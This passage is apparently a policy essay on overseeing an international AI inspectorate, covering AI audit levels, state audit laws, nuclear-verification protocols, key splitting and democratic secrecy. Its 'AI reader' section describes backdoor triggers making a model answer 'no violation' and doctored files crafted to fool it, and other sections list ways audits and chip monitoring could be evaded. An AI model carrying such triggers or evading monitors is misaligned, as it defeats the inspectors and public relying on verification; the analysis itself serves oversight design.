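The board has little protection from the government. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, and the board survived only because the Senate changed the bill. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The new chair and his chief of staff once worked for Ernst & Young, as did the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on firms' appeals. Kramer asks whether they stayed out of decisions about their old firm, and neither agency has said. The board has retreated in some areas, but its chair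 wants a permanent inspection programme for brokerage auditors by early 2027.

### Twelve months to repair a fault

The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private at first. If the firm hasn't dealt with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report, the board publishes them. The PCAOB (2026) did this with one earlier report in March and two more in September, so it has kept using the sanction despite the change of members.

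This gives a firm a strong reason to fix its faults, since doing so avoids the embarrassment. But its clients may rely on it for a year without knowing what the inspectors found. The board also decides in private whether a repair is good enough, so a lenient board could accept poor repairs. The Inspectorate's reviewer could allow the same 12 months for repairs but publish every criticism after five years, whether or not the fault was fixed. Readers could then judge whether she had accepted repairs too easily.

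### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want a similar system for AI, in which private auditors examine the developers and a public body oversees the auditors. They think governments would struggle to hire enough experts to do all the auditing themselves. Their four levels show how much a reader can rely on a given audit:

| Level | Length | Access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
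| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Questions put to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Parts of the model's internals, safety records, interviews across the company | Sophisticated fraud, and faults in areas the auditors didn't sample |
| 3. High | Several years | Everything inside the models, and any person, system or decision | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring system |
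| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the hardware and surprise visits by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit about $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 3, an oversight body would receive the full reports and could inspect the audits themselves. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it.

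To keep audits independent, the lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and payment must not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues also want to find ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they examine. Until then, an audit firm should avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, but Brundage and colleagues concede that this may be too strict for an industry with so few companies. Suppose each of the Inspectorate's 20 developers hired one audit firm and paid the same fee. A firm with no other business would need seven clients to stay below 15 percent, so the industry could support only two such firms, which would leave developers with very little choice of auditor.

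The auditors are already a small group that overlaps with the people who write the standards. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which might carry out the audits. Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that his own organisation, AVERI, had no interest in conducting audits. Seven months later, AVERI tested Google's model in the double-blind pilot, though a single pilot doesn't make it an audit firm.

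Brundage and colleagues model the public body mainly on the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company auditors. The new body would accredit auditors, have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and withdraw accreditation for serious failures. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. The PCAOB's experience since 2025 is a good argument for this, because one government could replace almost all its members.

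### Who checks the auditor under the new rules

Illinois was the first American state to pass a law requiring outside audits of the largest AI developers. From 2028, yearly audits will examine whether these developers comply with the law's rules on managing catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the comparable laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties.

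An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before the governor signed it, bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, and the lead auditor signs the report. But the section on audits doesn't assign anyone to license auditors or repeat their work.

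The developer also removes secrets from the report before sending it to the state. No state body has an explicit right to see the full version, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The developer must keep the full report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterward, so a later investigator may be able to examine it. The law would be stronger if the auditor also had to publish a cryptographic hash of the report on the day she signed it. An investigator could then check whether the report the developer handed over was the original.

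California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must join a state register before selling the AI audits it covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and a state agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also shows that earlier drafts barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit.

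The register depends on someone noticing a bad audit, and people who can't see the secrets will seldom notice one. A companion bill would have the same agency approve and regulate organisations that assess the risks of large models. A California State Senate page describes the bill as part of a voluntary system. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would make the government license and oversee such organisations.

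The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that Trump would name someone to oversee the accord. Unless that person can reopen the auditors' files, a company could hire a lenient auditor and face no consequences under the accord.

### Ending the chain

If every auditor needs an auditor, the chain seems endless. It needn't be expensive, though. If each layer redid 15 percent of the work of the layer below, the second layer would redo 30 files, the third four or five, and the fourth probably one. Even an infinite chain would add only

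200 × (0.15 + 0.15² + 0.15³ + …) ≈ 35 files.

But auditors in the upper layers would see too little to matter, and if one minister appoints every layer, a third adds almost nothing to the second. It is usually better for people on the same level to check one another.

In mutual review, audit teams from several states examine one another's work. Two teams that review each other can trade favours, so it is safer to arrange the reviews in a circle, where team A reviews B, B reviews C, and C reviews A. Drawing a new circle each year makes it harder to plan favours in advance.

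Rotation replaces the audit team every few years, and the new team starts by redoing some of its predecessor's files. The new team has little reason to defend the old team's mistakes, but it also knows the Inspectorate less well. If only two firms are available, each will expect the other to take over again, so it may be gentle about the other's work.

Rival auditors can work on the same files without seeing each other's results. This costs twice as much, but it gives an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose the first team finds 8 faults and the second finds 6, of which 4 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of

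8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

Together the teams found 10 faults, so about two remain. This assumes that a fault found by one team is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If both teams overlook the same well-hidden faults, the true number will be higher.

Delayed disclosure lets people check the auditors' work years later. Auditors who know that their working papers will be disclosed in ten years have to consider how a historian or a rival will judge that work. The delay has to be short enough that the auditors still have reputations to lose.

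Liability makes occasional checks more effective. Suppose an audit firm saves $100,000 by skipping a test, and checkers redo 15 percent of its audits. Skipping the test pays unless the penalty is more than

$100,000 / 0.15 ≈ $670,000,

which is above the whole estimated fee for a level 1 audit. Brundage and colleagues worry that such risks would lead auditors to refuse the most dangerous systems, where the public needs them most. They propose legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, with limits so that both the auditor and the developer can't escape responsibility for the same harm.

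### Control or paperwork

Sceptics of auditing think that extra layers can make oversight worse. An inspector who knows that someone will review her file spends more time on the file and less on the developer. Her reviewer, who also expects a review, carefully documents each step. Reviewers at every layer can most easily check whether the layer below completed its forms, so by the third layer nobody may be looking at an AI model at all. Each person can also assume that someone else will catch a mistake. Every layer needs scarce experts, whom AI companies already tempt away with large salaries, so adding reviewers may leave fewer experts to carry out inspections.

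The record gives this view some support. DigiNotar had an audit every year before its break-in. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as failures of auditing, and they say financial auditors' focus on procedure can still make them miss wider problems. In 2024, after two decades of inspections, PCAOB inspectors still found faults in 39 percent of the audits they examined. The Center for Audit Quality represents the profession, and its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) welcomes the latest results, but even it cautions that the findings aren't meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

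The sceptics are right about layers that only read the reports of the layer below. But a layer that goes back to the evidence can find a lot, as the inspector general did with the FBI's wiretap applications. The 39 percent figure can support either side, since it shows both that many audits were poor and that inspectors can discover this by looking at the underlying work. Kramer credits the board's inspections with substantial improvements over the years, though nobody can say how audits would have developed without them.

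The Inspectorate's states could plant faults to test whether a layer works. A small panel would write five false inspection files, each with a realistic mistake, and mix them into the sample. Since the log already contains dummy entries, these files could have genuine commitments and wouldn't stand out. The panel would reveal them after the second team finished its review. If the team had found four of the five, its opinion of the real files would deserve some weight. If it had found only one, the states should replace it. If the new team did no better, the states should abolish the layer and spend the money on inspectors.

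## Sharing control among states that distrust one another

Eight friendly states could share one reviewer, one panel of judges and one set of computers. Suppose instead that States A, B and C are allies, that D, E and F are their rivals, and that G and H side with neither. State D may suspect that an engineer cleared by State A is using her visit to spy. If she copies a file and flies home, State D can't turn to a court with authority over both governments. When inspectors plug a device into a data centre, State D worries that it transmits secrets, and the other states worry that State D has altered it to hide a violation.

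Arms control researchers have worked on this problem for nuclear warheads since the 1990s. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead on its way to be dismantled. She can't look inside, because the design is secret and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from helping others acquire such weapons.

### A red light and a green light

An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that measures a secret object and shows only whether it passed. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. As Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe it, a detector records gamma radiation from the container and an electronic unit compares it with the declared material. A green light means the material is there, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then deletes the data.

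The two countries tested it in June 2009 with their roles reversed, so that no real weapon secrets were at risk. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a mock bomb, which contained a cobalt source, and British inspectors followed the container through the process. The inspectors had to give up their phones and watches, and their hosts read their notes before they left. To protect the containers, the inspectors mixed glitter into the glue of the seals and photographed the random pattern, which would be very hard to copy. Both prototypes worked. But the hosts supplied the equipment for the secure area, and the exercise didn't include checking whether they had tampered with it.

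A second exercise in 2010, with Norway inspecting a British site, went worse. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether someone could bypass the seals or fool the detector. The hosts' vague terms also led to misunderstandings about what the building was for.

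The device later measured real plutonium, checking whether the ratio of two isotopes exceeded an agreed threshold, but the two governments still call it a research tool. The governments also distinguish trust in the other side from confidence in one's own ability to catch it cheating. An inspector who gets on well with her hosts may mistake trust for that confidence. The Inspectorate's staff could easily make this mistake after years of visiting the same 20 developers.

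### Who touched the device last

The host wants to be sure that the equipment leaks nothing, and the inspector wants to be sure that it reports accurately. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston call the first check certification and the second authentication. The two checks are hard to combine, because whoever handles a device last could have altered it. A device usually stays with the host before use, and the host won't let the inspector take it away afterwards in case it still holds secret measurements.

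Joint design helps because both sides know what every part should do. Britain and Norway used ordinary commercial parts and wrote two versions of the software to learn which was easier to check. But a shared design doesn't show that the copy being used follows it.

Random selection helps guard against tampering with inspection equipment. Suppose the host delivers ten identical devices, and the inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has altered one device, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it ends up in use. If the host has altered two or more, the inspector takes at least one of them home. The host can likewise protect itself by dismantling a random share of any devices that the inspector supplies.

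This works only if the people taking the devices apart can recognise an alteration, and a change inside a chip may be almost impossible to find. If one side controls the factory that made all ten chips, they could all share the same flaw. The British and Norwegian design also let inspectors check most modules after use, but not the one that had processed the data.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

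Glaser and colleagues designed a zero-knowledge protocol to avoid measuring the secret at all, and they illustrate it with two bags of marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that the bags hold equal numbers without revealing the number. She fills ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob counts the marbles in nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. Equal totals show that the bags match, and the random number hides how many marbles each bag held. Alice could cheat only if she made one pair unequal and Bob happened to leave that pair uncounted.

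*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) applies the idea to neutrons. A beam of neutrons passes through a warhead onto a set of detectors, and the pattern of counts would reveal the design. So the host secretly preloads each detector with the reverse of the expected pattern. If a detector would count N neutrons behind a genuine warhead, and N_max with nothing in the way, the host preloads N_max − N. After the exposure the detector shows

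(N_max − N) + N = N_max.

Suppose N_max is 1,000. The host preloads 700 counts on the detector behind a dense part that lets 300 neutrons through, and 200 counts on the detector behind a thin part that lets 800 through. Both detectors end at about 1,000, as if nothing had been in the beam. If someone has removed plutonium from the dense part and 400 neutrons get through, that detector ends at 1,100.

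A host with a fake warhead could preload detectors to suit it. To guard against this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes behind which object, and the objects include a reference warhead that she believes to be genuine. With one reference and one fake, the host escapes detection half the time in a single round and about 3 percent of the time over five rounds.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate the risk for ten objects, nine of them fake. The host prepares nine sets of detectors for the fakes and one for the reference. All ten match with a probability of 1 in 10. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the test misses at most 10 percent of the time in their example. The host's chance of success is then at most

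0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

A second independent round reduces it to about 4 percent.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method with blocks of aluminium and steel in place of warheads. Their detectors had no electronics to tamper with, only droplets that turned into bubbles when neutrons struck them, and each of the seven detectors collected about 1,200 bubbles. When the two objects were identical, the counts differed from the expected number only by random noise. Three of the four altered arrangements stood out clearly. The fourth had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and chance alone would produce a result that unusual about 1.3 percent of the time. They suggest a stricter threshold or more rounds for such cases. They used only one angle and one neutron energy, so there is still much to test.

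The protocol protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest, because a mismatch reveals something about how the objects differ. This gives the host another reason not to cheat. The inspector also needs at least one genuine warhead for comparison, perhaps taken from a missile she picks herself.

Later designs deal with who makes the equipment. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector makes the detectors and records how each one scatters laser light, so the host can't swap them unnoticed. The host destroys a few at random to check that they contain nothing extra. According to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, however, decades of research haven't produced a fully worked-out optimal protocol.

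The Inspectorate can compare digests of two models' weights to check whether the files are identical, so it doesn't need neutrons for this. It also has to check chips, sensors and cables, where the warhead researchers' random choices are directly useful.

### How chemical weapons inspectors keep secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has rules for handling secrets from rival states. The confidentiality policy that the OPCW (2017) revised sorts them by the damage that disclosure could do:

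| Level | Damage from disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | General reports on verification |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection plans and reports |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, site plans, customer lists |

A state classifies the information it supplies, and the OPCW's director-general classifies what the staff produce. A state may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. The most sensitive documents can stay at the inspected site, where inspectors read them during the visit, and inspectors may not record unrelated secrets they happen to see. The OPCW notifies a state at least 30 days before letting an employee see confidential information about that state, rather than relying on a common clearance.

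If a state suspects a leak, the director-general must investigate. A state unhappy with the result can turn to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions. The commission first tries mediation, normally through five members from different regions. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations, though two states can agree in advance to accept a binding decision. When the members can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of the full commission, which takes at least 14 votes.

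The OPCW may be a party to a dispute, so the OPCW commission recommended that the Permanent Court of Arbitration serve as the commission's registry, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) announced a mock case for that year to practise conciliation and arbitration. The Inspectorate should also hold mock cases, to look for gaps in the rules before its first real dispute.

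These procedures deal mainly with leaks, but the Inspectorate would also need a way to settle complaints that a state has marked something secret to hide a violation.

### What an AI agreement could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months:

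| Layer | How it works | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside AI chips | Chips log traces of what they ran, for confidential analysis | Secure designs that both sides can vet, and possibly new chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Suitable devices, analysis methods and trusted computers |
| Analog sensors | Power readings show how much computing took place, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and ways to spot faked work |
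| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Protection from their own governments |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Little new technology |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Little new technology, though outsiders can't easily check the results |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully built. For now, a determined state could probably evade the first three. The other three are closer to being ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. The paper also warns that verification could concentrate power, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips.

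Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most of the mechanisms they examined need years of research first. Extra access can often substitute for missing technology. They expect one kind of secure processor, which engineers could add to existing chips, to take less than two years to design and test.

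Both papers discuss compute accounting, which adds up what a data centre's chips did. A centre with 10,000 chips has

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million

chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm 6.9 million hours of permitted work, the remaining 300,000 can't support a forbidden training run that needs 3 million. But ten such centres working together would have enough, which is why Scher and Thiergart worry about training spread over many sites.

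Rerunning samples requires a computer that neither side can use to steal the other's secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. A developer's chips would commit to their data as they ran, and the neutral centre would later confirm that the developer had supplied the same data for testing. Harack thinks today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets that a great power is determined to steal. He expects a sturdier system to take a few years. He also says the method from the 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute could work at scale today. That is optimistic, because the trial used GPT-2 and public data.

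### An AI reader that forgets

Some questions need judgement, such as whether a developer's internal messages show that it concealed a dangerous result. Neither side wants the other's staff to read its messages, but an AI system could read them inside a sealed computer, give one agreed answer, and then be erased along with its copies of the files. Scher and Thiergart briefly mention a mutually trusted AI system that would evaluate models, and say it depends on favourable developments in the technology. Harack explains that machines in general are attractive because people remember what they see, whereas both sides can inspect code down to the byte and make sure it keeps only what the job requires.

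That argument works for a short program but not for a language model. Both sides can confirm that they loaded the same weights, but nobody can read billions of numbers and predict how the model will judge every file. Whoever trained it could have hidden a trigger, such as a phrase that makes it answer "no violation". State D, the host, would also insist on examining the model beforehand to make sure it leaked nothing, and could then try doctored files on its copy until one fooled the model.

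Even short answers can reveal secrets, since 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from about a million. The states would have to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers.

Erasing the reader also removes the best evidence of a mistake. If the reader wrongly accused State D, nobody could ask it why. The outsiders who studied OpenAI's agents in July 2026 couldn't rule out that the model helping them had misled them, but they could go back to the transcripts.

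A safer arrangement would use two models, one from each side, and mix in planted files with known answers. If each model missed a violation 10 percent of the time and their errors were independent, both would miss it 1 percent of the time. But models trained on similar text probably make similar mistakes. The original files should stay sealed at the site so that people can read them if the models disagree or someone appeals. Until such a system has survived determined attempts to fool it, the Inspectorate should use AI readers to decide which files people read first, not to clear a state.

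### Splitting the keys

The Inspectorate encrypts its case files. If it held the only key, a rival intelligence service would need to recruit only one technician to read them. The eight states can instead each hold a share of the key, so that any five together can use it.

Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. In its simplest form any two holders suffice. Take the secret 7 and a random number 3, and do all arithmetic as remainders after division by 11. The shares are points on the line

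f(x) = 7 + 3x.

State A gets f(1) = 10 and State B gets f(2) = 2. Together they can find the slope by computing 2 − 10 = −8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. Subtracting 3 from State A's 10 gives the secret, 7. State A alone learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has a line that passes through State A's point. To require five states to recover the secret, the formula uses four random numbers, with powers of x up to the fourth.

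The right threshold depends on the alliances. If the largest bloc has b of the n states, the threshold k should satisfy

b < k ≤ n − b,

so that the bloc can neither open a file alone nor stop everyone else from opening it. With eight states and blocs of three, k can be 4 or 5. Five is safer, because a bloc would then have to win over both neutral states. If either bloc grew to four, no threshold would satisfy both conditions.

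States A, B, C, G and H could still open a file about State D without a share from any of D's allies. The rule should also require a share from each bloc for model weights and hazardous tests, but not for evidence of the Inspectorate's own misconduct, because a single bloc could then block access to the evidence.

The states' computers should create the key jointly, since an Inspectorate that made the key and then split it could keep a copy. The computers can also decrypt one file at a time without assembling the key. But anyone who has read a file could keep a copy of it, and splitting the key can't prevent that.

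### Witnesses, panels and deadlock

The earlier plan for the log required six of eight witnesses to countersign each new version. With rival states involved, either bloc of three could stop the log by refusing to sign. If the requirement were lowered to five, three dishonest witnesses could sign two conflicting versions, and a different pair of honest witnesses could complete each one in good faith.

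To withstand a dishonest bloc of b among N witnesses, the required number of signatures k has to meet two conditions:

2k − N > b and k ≤ N − b.

No value of k works for eight witnesses and a bloc of three. The Inspectorate should therefore add two witnesses from countries outside the agreement and require seven of the ten to sign. Two conflicting versions could then both get enough signatures only if at least four witnesses signed both, which is more than either bloc has.

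For disputes that divide the blocs, a panel of five would replace the single reviewer and her judges. Each bloc would supply two members, and G and H would draw lots to decide who chairs. No member would sit in a case about her own state. Each state would vet its own nominees, and every other state could reject up to three a year without giving reasons. Further objections would need evidence, so a state couldn't block every nominee.

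Panel members would read the most sensitive files at the site. The host could check the panel's notes for secrets, as in the British and Norwegian exercise, but only after the panel had logged a commitment to the notes and sealed a copy on site. If the host struck out too much, a second panel could compare the edited notes with the sealed copy.

A four-fifths majority would need at least one vote from each bloc, so deadlocks would be common. The agreement has to specify what happens then:

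| Decision | Agreement needed | Result of a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Open a case file | Five of eight states | The file stays closed, and the Inspectorate publishes each state's vote |
| Enter a disputed room | Inspectors and host, or four panel members within 48 hours | The Inspectorate reports the site as unverified |
| Extend an emergency suspension | Four of five panel members | The order lapses after 14 days |
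| Keep a passage secret | Four of five panel members | The passage appears after 90 days, unless it contains weights, hazardous test content or unrepaired security flaws |
| Declare a state compliant | Four of five panel members | The Inspectorate reports the state as unverified |

A state that benefits from the default outcome has a reason to stall the panel's decision. Under these rules, State D cannot keep a clean record by blocking a decision, because it is then recorded as "unverified". Suspensions are harder to design because they lapse after 14 days, so a state could protect a dangerous training run by waiting. But if a suspension lasted until the panel agreed to lift it, State D's rivals could keep its best laboratory closed indefinitely. The 14-day limit reduces that abuse but risks letting a dangerous run resume.

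### What citizens would learn

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, member governments routinely receive one another's declarations and general verification reports. The governments' joint bodies can decide to release general information to the public, but releasing anything more specific normally requires the consent of the state concerned. An agreement can therefore thoroughly reassure governments while their citizens learn almost nothing.

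AI verification could work the same way. The inspector would see the green light and tell her government, which might not tell anyone else. That government might also keep quiet about a rival's violation to protect a spy or gain something in negotiations.

Rival governments have good reason to catch one another cheating, but they may all want to hide an accident that would alarm their own voters. Split keys and mixed panels would then protect the secret, because every key-holder would want to keep it. Britain and Norway argue that the wider international community would have more confidence in a process developed by many countries than in a bilateral one. Involving more countries would help other governments more than their citizens.

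The agreement should give citizens some information that no government can withhold. Each year, the Inspectorate would publish whether each state was compliant, unverified or in violation, along with the votes in any deadlock. Universities and newspapers could keep copies of the public log. Each parliament would get the same report as its government, with the same deletions. These rights would be worth much less in a state without a free press or an independent parliament, where citizens might have to rely on what people abroad published.

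## Deciding whether the public has gained control or only a new party to trust

An agreement among eight governments can give their citizens a yearly verdict and no means of disputing it. Better technology may not change that. A citizen who used to take the word of the Inspectorate's director might now have to take the word of a cryptographer, a chip maker and a reviewer with a security clearance. She can ask five questions to find out whether she has gained any control:

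1. Does the public know that the secret exists?
2. Did the public, or the people it elected, approve the rules of secrecy?
3. Can the public understand the evidence, or at least choose who interprets it?
4. Can someone independent of the Inspectorate contest the result?
5. Does a failed check have consequences that the Inspectorate can't prevent?

Political theorists studied these questions, mostly in relation to spying and war, long before anyone proposed to inspect AI developers. They disagree about how much of the problem any institution can solve.

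### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

An agency that openly refuses to release photographs of detainees is keeping a shallow secret, because people know there is something to argue about. The secret would be deep if nobody outside the agency knew the photographs existed. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) takes these terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had used them for private disputes, such as contract disputes. It turns them into a scale for government secrets, on which depth depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learned it.

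The kinds of people who know a secret can matter more than how many know it. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Intelligence officers tend to have similar training and duties, so telling more of them would change little. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers might get the plot called off, because such killings are illegal and the lawyers' main job is to enforce the law. Similarly, an informal pause that 80 inspectors know about could be a deeper secret than one known to only an inspector, the cleared reviewer and an official from a rival state.

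Freedom of information laws and lawsuits don't work well against deep secrets, because a person has to know roughly what to ask for. Pozen warns that such laws may push officials towards deeper secrecy, where requests can't reach them. He prefers rules that make officials disclose, without waiting for a request, the types of action they take, the reasons, the procedure and the legal authority, but not the details of each case. He calls this second-order disclosure. One model is Sweden's official register, in which government departments list their documents.

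The Inspectorate's log looks like such a register but discloses less. Its entries are commitments mixed with dummies, so readers can't tell whether an entry represents a warrant, a suspension order or nothing. The Inspectorate should therefore publish a list of the kinds of document it produces, including notes of informal requests and interpretations of its own powers. It would have to list any new kind of document before anyone could use it.

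Even then, the public can know very little. Pozen concedes that hardly any secret is deep if it is described vaguely enough. Everyone knows that the Inspectorate looks for dangerous models, but a developer's employees could know this and still not realize that inspectors may read their private messages. The description has to be specific enough for the people affected to object. Public knowledge of a secret also doesn't make it lawful. The legal scholar Condon examines shallow secrets that hide illegal or possibly illegal government conduct.

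### Agreeing to the rules of secrecy

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in a 1999 essay, *Democratic Secrecy*, that the conflict between secrecy and openness arises within democracy itself. Citizens need information to hold officials to account, but they may also want policies that publicity would ruin. He proposed that citizens publicly debate and decide what kinds of things officials may hide and why, without seeing the secrets themselves.

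He and Amy Gutmann had proposed a more precise test in 1996. Under it, officials may keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are withholding details. Citizens must be able to judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards. A parliament could approve many of the Inspectorate's rules on these terms, such as keeping test questions secret until they are retired and withholding the breakdown of suspension orders by state for two years. It couldn't approve an interpretation of the law that it had never seen. One of the principles for reform in *Secret Law* (2018) is that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law.

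Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, sympathises with Thompson but finds a gap in his argument. He holds that the same democratic values support both openness and secrecy, yet she can't find values in his essay that support both. He seems to rely partly on hypothetical consent, the idea that citizens would agree to the secret policy if asked. Her own argument starts from a general right to the information people need to act for themselves. People disagree about what that information is, so a political decision has to settle what the right covers. The resulting law creates both a right to know some things and permission to withhold others.

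Hypothetical consent would be too easy for the Inspectorate to claim, since its director could always say that reasonable citizens would have agreed, while an actual vote is harder to invent. Pozen accepts that secrecy can have a respectable democratic basis if the public expressly grants the authority to keep certain secrets, officials use that authority faithfully and someone later reviews the results. The eight parliaments could therefore approve the Inspectorate's secrecy rules for five years at a time, with the rules expiring unless the parliaments vote to renew them.

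In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Sagar doubts that public rules will restrain officials much. Giving reasons for a secret can reveal part of it, and the executive decides how much harm the reasons would do. It can therefore excuse itself from explaining, or give reasons too general for anyone to assess. Sagar cites the budget of the American intelligence agencies, where officials repeatedly refused to disclose even the total. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, told Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about why it had gone up or down, which would soon lead to disclosure of the details.

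Congress overruled this argument in 2007, when it ordered the government to publish the total every year. The government has done so since, and the details have mostly stayed secret. This counts somewhat against Sagar, because it shows that a legislature can reject the executive's estimate of harm, although it took decades to obtain this one number.

### Good faith that overseers cannot prove

Parliaments usually respond to the problem by appointing someone to look at the secrets for them. Sagar thinks this moves the danger of abuse rather than removing it. Alexander Hamilton, who co-wrote the best-known defence of the US Constitution, trusted legislatures partly because he was sure at least one honest member would notice a conspiracy and warn the voters. A committee that handles secrets has to forbid its members from giving such warnings on their own, because if any member could disclose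 a secret alone, there would be no point in leaving the decision to the committee.

The committee therefore needs a rule for settling disagreements, such as a majority vote. A majority from the governing party may help the government hide its mistakes, while one from the opposition may release embarrassing secrets for political advantage. Citizens can't tell whether the committee is doing either of these or behaving well, so even honest members can't give them a good reason to trust it.

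More staff, better access and special courts wouldn't answer this objection. Sagar treats those as practical matters that institutions can improve, and he accepts that some committees may work well, but he argues that citizens won't know when they do. Opening the files years later helps only partly, because a later government decides what to release and may have its own reasons to withhold or publish. He concludes that democracies depend heavily on leaks, which makes him uneasy because it leaves oversight to newspapers and the character of individual officials.

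The cryptographic tools weaken one step of Sagar's argument, the assumption that citizens must either see the secret or trust someone who has seen it. For a narrow claim, such as whether all 200 inspections had prior warrants, a zero-knowledge proof lets them check the answer without doing either. Commitments stop a later government from rewriting an old report before releasing it, though that government could still refuse to open them.

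His argument still holds for claim F, that the Inspectorate's decisions were sound and even-handed, because the public can't check the reviewer's opinion of a suspension against files it can't read. A team can test her attention by planting faulty files among the real ones and publishing how many she found. But a reviewer who catches every planted fault might still keep quiet about a real one that would embarrass a friend.

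### Accountability without a world electorate

Even a well-informed public needs some way to act, and an international inspectorate has no single public. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe two models of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. The delegation model gives that right to those who granted the power, and the participation model gives it to everyone affected by its use. In a democracy, voters roughly make up both groups. Across borders the groups differ, and no world electorate combines them.

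The eight governments delegated power to the Inspectorate, so they can replace its director. The Inspectorate also affects developers' employees, customers who depend on a suspended model, and anyone a dangerous model might harm, including people in countries that never signed the agreement. An inspectorate could satisfy all eight governments even if most of these people had no way to complain.

Grant and Keohane break accountability into seven mechanisms so that reformers can improve one without waiting for a world parliament. Applied to the Inspectorate, they look like this:

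| Mechanism | Who could use it against the Inspectorate |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | The director, against her own staff |
| Supervisory | The eight governments, by reviewing or replacing the director |
| Fiscal | Whoever approves the budget |
| Legal | Developers and employees, in court |
| Market | Experts who refuse to work there, or states that buy their tests elsewhere |
| Peer | National institutes that repeat its tests and criticise them |
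| Reputational | The press and the public, in any country |

Citizens of countries outside the agreement have at best the forms of accountability in the last few rows of the table. In a workshop memo, Keohane (2006) discusses a stricter definition, under which peer, market and reputational pressure don't count as accountability because nobody is specifically entitled to an answer. He was sympathetic to precise definitions but questioned drawing the line so sharply. The strict definition is safer for judging the Inspectorate, because under a looser one it could call itself accountable just because a newspaper had criticised it.

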